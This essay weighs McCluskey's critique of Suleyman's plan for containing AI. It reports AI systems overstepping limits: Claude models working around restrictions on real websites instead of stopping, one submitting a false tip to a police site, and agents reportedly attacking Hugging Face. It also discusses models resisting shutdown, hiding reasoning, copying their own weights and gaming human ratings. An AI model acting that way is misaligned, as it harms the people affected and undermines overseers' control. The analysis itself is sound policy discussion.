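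Fifteen years after Drexler's forecast, a few venture capitalists were talking about investing a few million dollars in nanotechnology over several years, but then the dot-com crash made them cautious. Most of the funding came from government grants, often for chemistry and physics projects that had adopted the fashionable nanotechnology label. In 2022, by contrast, venture capitalists put billions into AI start-ups, some only months old and run by people with short track records.

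This is useful evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong. But they can invest without believing that a company will change the world, or even that it will probably succeed. A start-up with a 5% chance of returning 50 times the investment returns 2.5 times the investment on average, so a fund can sensibly back it while expecting it to fail. Some investors may just hope to sell to someone more excited than they are.

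Investment also helps cause the progress it seems to predict, because billions of dollars pay for chips and researchers. Nanotechnology never had funding on that scale, which may partly explain its slow progress.

The dot-com boom is a more awkward comparison for McCluskey. Investors also put a lot of money into internet companies, many of which failed, although the internet later changed daily life. A reader can infer from the investment in AI that it is unlike nanotechnology in 2001, but not whether it will matter about as much as the internet or, as Suleyman believes, far more.

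## Did McCluskey think Suleyman's plan for containing AI could work?

McCluskey doubted that the plan could work, partly because he couldn't tell what Suleyman wanted it to achieve. On Bayesian Investor, he complained that he could "only guess" what containment meant. The book does define the word, so the complaint is wrong if taken literally, but a reader could know the definition and still not know which AI systems to control or shut down. McCluskey's criticism is much stronger when he says he found little about whether some rules are easier to enforce than others.

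According to SuperSummary, Suleyman suggests asking whether a technology is general or specific, how quickly it is becoming cheaper and simpler, whether it can act autonomously, and whether it favours attack or defence. These questions help explain why AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. They are less useful for comparing rules about AI, because the rules apply to the same cheap, general technology. This is true, for example, of a ban on models that retrain themselves and a ban on models that write campaign adverts.

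Enforcing a rule depends largely on whether an inspector could detect violations. The largest training runs need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. An inspector can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon. Self-improvement is harder to detect because, from outside the company, an AI system writing the code to train its successor looks like ordinary software engineering.

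### One sentence on self-improvement and autonomy

Suleyman advises against recursive self-improvement and autonomy, but McCluskey counted only one sentence about avoiding them. He thought Suleyman might consider these rules no more important than a ban on using AI for electioneering.

The book does discuss the danger of autonomous AI. It lists autonomy as one of the four features that make the wave hard to contain, and Mitcham and Fuchs quote Suleyman on AI systems "conducting their own R&D cycles". But McCluskey thought the book lacked advice on how to stop this.

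Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he would step back from self-improvement and autonomy when it became necessary. But when Rob Wiblin asked which commitments should become law, Suleyman listed audits of the size of each company's latest model, a framework for harmful capabilities such as coaching people to make weapons, and a ban on electioneering. He didn't list limits on self-improvement or autonomy, so McCluskey's "Maybe" was, if anything, too generous.

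In fairness, Wiblin had asked about promises that companies had just made to the White House, and Suleyman thought the danger from self-improvement was about ten years away. But laws take years to pass, and Suleyman didn't say how he would know when to step back.

### Suleyman's red lines at Microsoft

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) described the "humanist" superintelligence he wanted to build at Microsoft. It would far exceed people at particular tasks, have limited autonomy and stay under human control. His best example is a medical system that solved 85% of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, of which doctors solve about 20% at most. He argued that such narrow systems are easier to contain. He also used "containment" more narrowly than in the book, to mean securing and controlling an AI system, and used "alignment" to mean making the system care enough about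 humans not to harm them.

He then admitted to a serious problem. Developers, along with every other company and government, would have to keep containing and aligning a system that continually improved itself, forever. He had met nobody with "a reassuring answer" to how they could guarantee its safety.

On the same day, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quoted Suleyman as saying of recursive self-improvement (RSI), "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should", a clear change from 2023, when he had kept Inflection out of it. Yet *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* reports him telling Semafor that a humanist superintelligence could not have total autonomy or the capacity to improve itself. Perhaps he meant that AI could help Microsoft's researchers build the next model, but that no finished product should rewrite itself. But the first can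 gradually become the second as researchers approve more of the AI's changes and check fewer of them. A useful rule would have to specify how much checking is enough.

Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Suleyman was willing to give up some capability to keep humans in control, though he still called himself an accelerationist. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, he later told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us".

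Microsoft has since become more specific about what to watch for. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers models that can do expert-level work autonomously, including AI research, and models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars Microsoft's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft will guide development from 2027. This is much closer to what McCluskey wanted than anything in the book's definition, although Microsoft can change its own rules.

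The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes Suleyman's newest and simplest position, from 30 November, that "if we can't align it we should not build it". If there is still no reassuring answer about safety, this seems to rule out superintelligence for now. He could reply that narrow systems are different, but the three uses he described in 2025 include a broad one, an AI companion to help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported.

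Someone also has to decide whether a model is aligned. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Suleyman wants companies to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. He said companies had for years discussed placing independent evaluators in their offices, but had not settled who would be neutral, what the evaluators would do or when they would start.

### McCluskey's own rule

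Two years after the review, McCluskey offered his own answer on Bayesian Investor. He hoped regulators could restrict research that makes AI more "agentic" (better at pursuing goals through its own actions) while sparing research that improves prediction. He expected AI to become superhuman at prediction before steering events, and he thought safety mostly requires excellent predictions of which strategies carry which risks.

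The distinction makes sense, but it would be hard to enforce. Developers built today's agents from models that first learned to predict text. If a model can predict which of ten actions will make the most money, a short program can carry out that action. Better prediction therefore produces better agents, even if nobody does research on agents.

McCluskey knew that people would find ways around rules like this. In the late 20th century, the US government restricted exports of cryptography so broadly that a T-shirt printed with an encryption algorithm counted as a munition. He thought some AI advances might be nearly as simple as that algorithm, and that a regulator might not recognise others, such as a faster way to multiply matrices, as relevant to AI. Regulators can currently tell which chips matter, but under a long ban someone would be tempted to design powerful chips that fell outside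 the legal definition. He also worried that developers who evaded the law would take less thoughtful risks than today's companies.

McCluskey's solution was to wait for better AI that could help judge what broke the rules. He wanted to prepare for a possible shutdown of AI development around 2027, which he thought had about a 30% chance of being politically feasible, and he hoped that year's AI systems would be able to help. Regulators would then be relying on the technology they were trying to control, and McCluskey acknowledged that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not trust those systems.

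### An Apollo programme for safety

McCluskey liked Suleyman's proposed Apollo programme for areas where researchers roughly agree on what they want, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He thought a single, centrally organised project was risky elsewhere, because researchers disagree about how to tell an AI what goals to follow and may not yet be asking the right questions. Such a project could discourage new approaches that might be safer.

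In his review of *Uncontrollable*, McCluskey added that Apollo had used rocket scientists with proven expertise, whereas AI safety has many people who think they are experts and are nowhere near agreement about whose ideas are most promising. Mitcham and Fuchs made a similar point using the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. NASA could tell whether it had succeeded, but people disagree about what would count as solving a social problem.

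The best reply is that a government can spend a lot of money without putting one organisation in charge. According to a review on CUNY Academic Commons, Suleyman wants AI companies to spend 20% of their research and development funds on safety. This would avoid the central project McCluskey feared and could let each company pursue different ideas, but companies might relabel ordinary product work as safety research, much as he had seen happen with nanotechnology. Somebody would still have to judge which work was worthwhile, and McCluskey later called telling good solutions from bad ones the hardest part.

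McCluskey's main example of an unsolved problem was RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. He thought it would be adequate only if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. The method's weakness is that people can reward answers that only look good. Suleyman was more hopeful in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that larger models had proved easier to align and that Inflection used RLHF heavily.

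The evidence in late 2026 is mixed. McCluskey wrote in 2025 that AI models understood Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics better than 90% of people do, and that developers could at least partly give them new goals. But a model can understand a rule without following it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

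This shows that the combination of training methods developers now use is still unreliable, which makes McCluskey's doubt look reasonable. RLHF may not be the cause of the behaviour, because developers combine it with other methods, including training on tasks that a computer can mark automatically.

### Limits on copying model weights

Suleyman also recommends using computer security to limit the copying of model weights. This reminded McCluskey of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomeres usually shorten each time a cell divides, until the cell stops dividing, which may limit cancer. A similar limit on AI would prevent a dangerous model from being copied thousands of times.

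Unlike a cell with telomeres, a file doesn't wear out when someone copies it, so the limit has to come from the computers that hold the file. McCluskey therefore couldn't see how the limit would work without dramatic restrictions on where developers could use the weights, and he asked how anyone could reliably stop an AI from copying its own weights.

Security researchers have since given a partial answer. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand most attacks by the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Anthropic said in 2025 that it also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, a limit that applies equally to a human thief and to the model itself. A one-terabyte file would take about 28 hours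 to leave at 10 megabytes a second, and nearly four months at a hundredth of that speed, which gives staff much longer to notice.

These measures make copying harder but don't meet McCluskey's standard of "reliably". They also confirm his point about restrictions, because a company that serves customers from many data centres has more copies to guard. A model that writes a company's code already works inside its systems, like a trusted employee. The worry is no longer only theoretical, since Herrera reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

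No such limit can protect weights that a developer has published. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that publishing every new generation of frontier models would eventually give small groups, or even individuals, the powers of a state. He accepted one critic's point that preventing this is like catching rain in your hands, and admitted that his position suited his own business. He expected open models to stay two to three years behind the best ones for at least five years. By late 2026 the best open models, which are Chinese, were only some months behind. Even perfect security at the leading companies might therefore delay the spread of similar capabilities by less than a year.

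### Openness about failures

Suleyman wants AI developers to share information about their failures, as the aviation industry does after plane crashes. McCluskey thought this reflected "a somewhat optimistic guess" about how gradually failures would become more serious. Airlines can learn from a crash because most planes keep flying safely, and regulators can ground a faulty model before another crash. If the first serious AI failure were a catastrophe, developers might have no chance to apply what they learned.

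So far, small failures have come first. Anthropic judged that Claude's unintended actions had minimal impact, but it still published them and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is roughly what Suleyman had in mind. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

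California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, wouldn't necessarily have made Anthropic report it sooner. The law requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it mostly covers incidents that injure or kill people and deception that substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe, so a false tip that went to spam would probably not count. The state also keeps individual reports confidential, so other developers may learn little from them, whereas aviation investigators publish their findings.

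In 2023, Suleyman proposed a compromise in which companies would tell each other about weaknesses and keep them confidential for about 60 days before making them public. He left it off his list of legal requirements because he thought it was "a bit complicated". Such sharing would help with ordinary mistakes, but it would not answer McCluskey's objection if a model behaved well until it was capable enough to do serious harm.

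### Should critics build AI?

McCluskey wrote that Suleyman wants critics to "work on advancing AI capabilities", but the book's recommendation is weaker. Mitcham and Fuchs quote it as "credible critics must become practitioners", and the P2P Foundation's notes describe the aim as building safe technology with controls included from the start. A critic could do that by designing audits or security tools, without making any model more powerful.

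McCluskey's version is closer to Suleyman's claim in the interview that people have to be building AI to make progress on safety. Otherwise, he thought, they would always be a couple of years behind.

McCluskey complained that this advice relies on controversial assumptions that Suleyman doesn't adequately explain. One is that staying out of AI development changes nothing. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that "me not participating" would not make the models less likely to be built. He may have been right about a single company. Inflection planned to have 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips running by the end of 2023, and if it hadn't bought them, a competitor probably would have.

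But this argument is about whether dangerous models will exist, and Suleyman also cares about when. His third step is to slow development to gain time. If that time is valuable, a talented team that brings dangerous models forward by a month does some harm, even if the models were inevitable. The argument also fails if everyone uses it, because a hundred companies that each make no difference alone can make a large one together.

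The other assumption is that insiders keep their influence, and Suleyman's own career casts some doubt on it. He says DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of selling to Google. They later tried to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. Suleyman also spent two years helping to set up an outside ethics board at Google, whose nine members could only advise. Critics objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Half the board had gone within a week. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then lost interest in an independent DeepMind.

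Few critics will ever have as much leverage as a founder selling a company that Google badly wants, and even that leverage wasn't enough. Suleyman summed this up as "power doesn't want that". He also recalled that the philosopher Toby Ord had visited DeepMind nearly every week for years, and said he wasn't sure how much impact the visits had.

Suleyman can point to some successes. Inflection was one of seven companies that agreed to the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023, which gave him a say in discussions that most critics never joined. Leaving a company can also have an effect. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Herrera reports that within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow AI development. Coxon's resignation may not have caused this,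 but people probably paid more attention to the warning because Coxon had worked there. This suggests that critics can gain influence by joining a company, though they may have to leave to use it.

### The steps McCluskey passed over

McCluskey's sample of the plan's recommendations left out audits, chip choke points, regulation and treaties. These are the most relevant to his question about enforcement, so the plan deserved fuller consideration than he gave it.

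Chips are the clearest case, because few companies make the advanced ones. Suleyman estimated in 2023 that US export controls were slowing Chinese developers by 30% to 50%. The developers could partly make up for weaker chips by buying more, but he expected losing the next generation of chips to hurt them much more. He preferred professional security testers to academics as auditors, because academics might take what they learned to a competitor. Testers have a commercial reason to keep secrets but can still announce whether a company meets a standard.

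Mitcham and Fuchs considered all ten steps and were harsher about the plan as a whole. They called many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They thought government regulation and international agreements were among the more sensible ones, but doubted that American or European leadership could produce global rules, or that any country or international body could detect and stop dangerous AI everywhere.

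McCluskey made nearly the opposite complaint, that the advice was too ordinary. Both criticisms can be right because they apply to different steps. A company could start publishing its failures tomorrow, but that wouldn't stop a reckless competitor. A treaty might, but only if rival governments agreed to it and could check each other's compliance.
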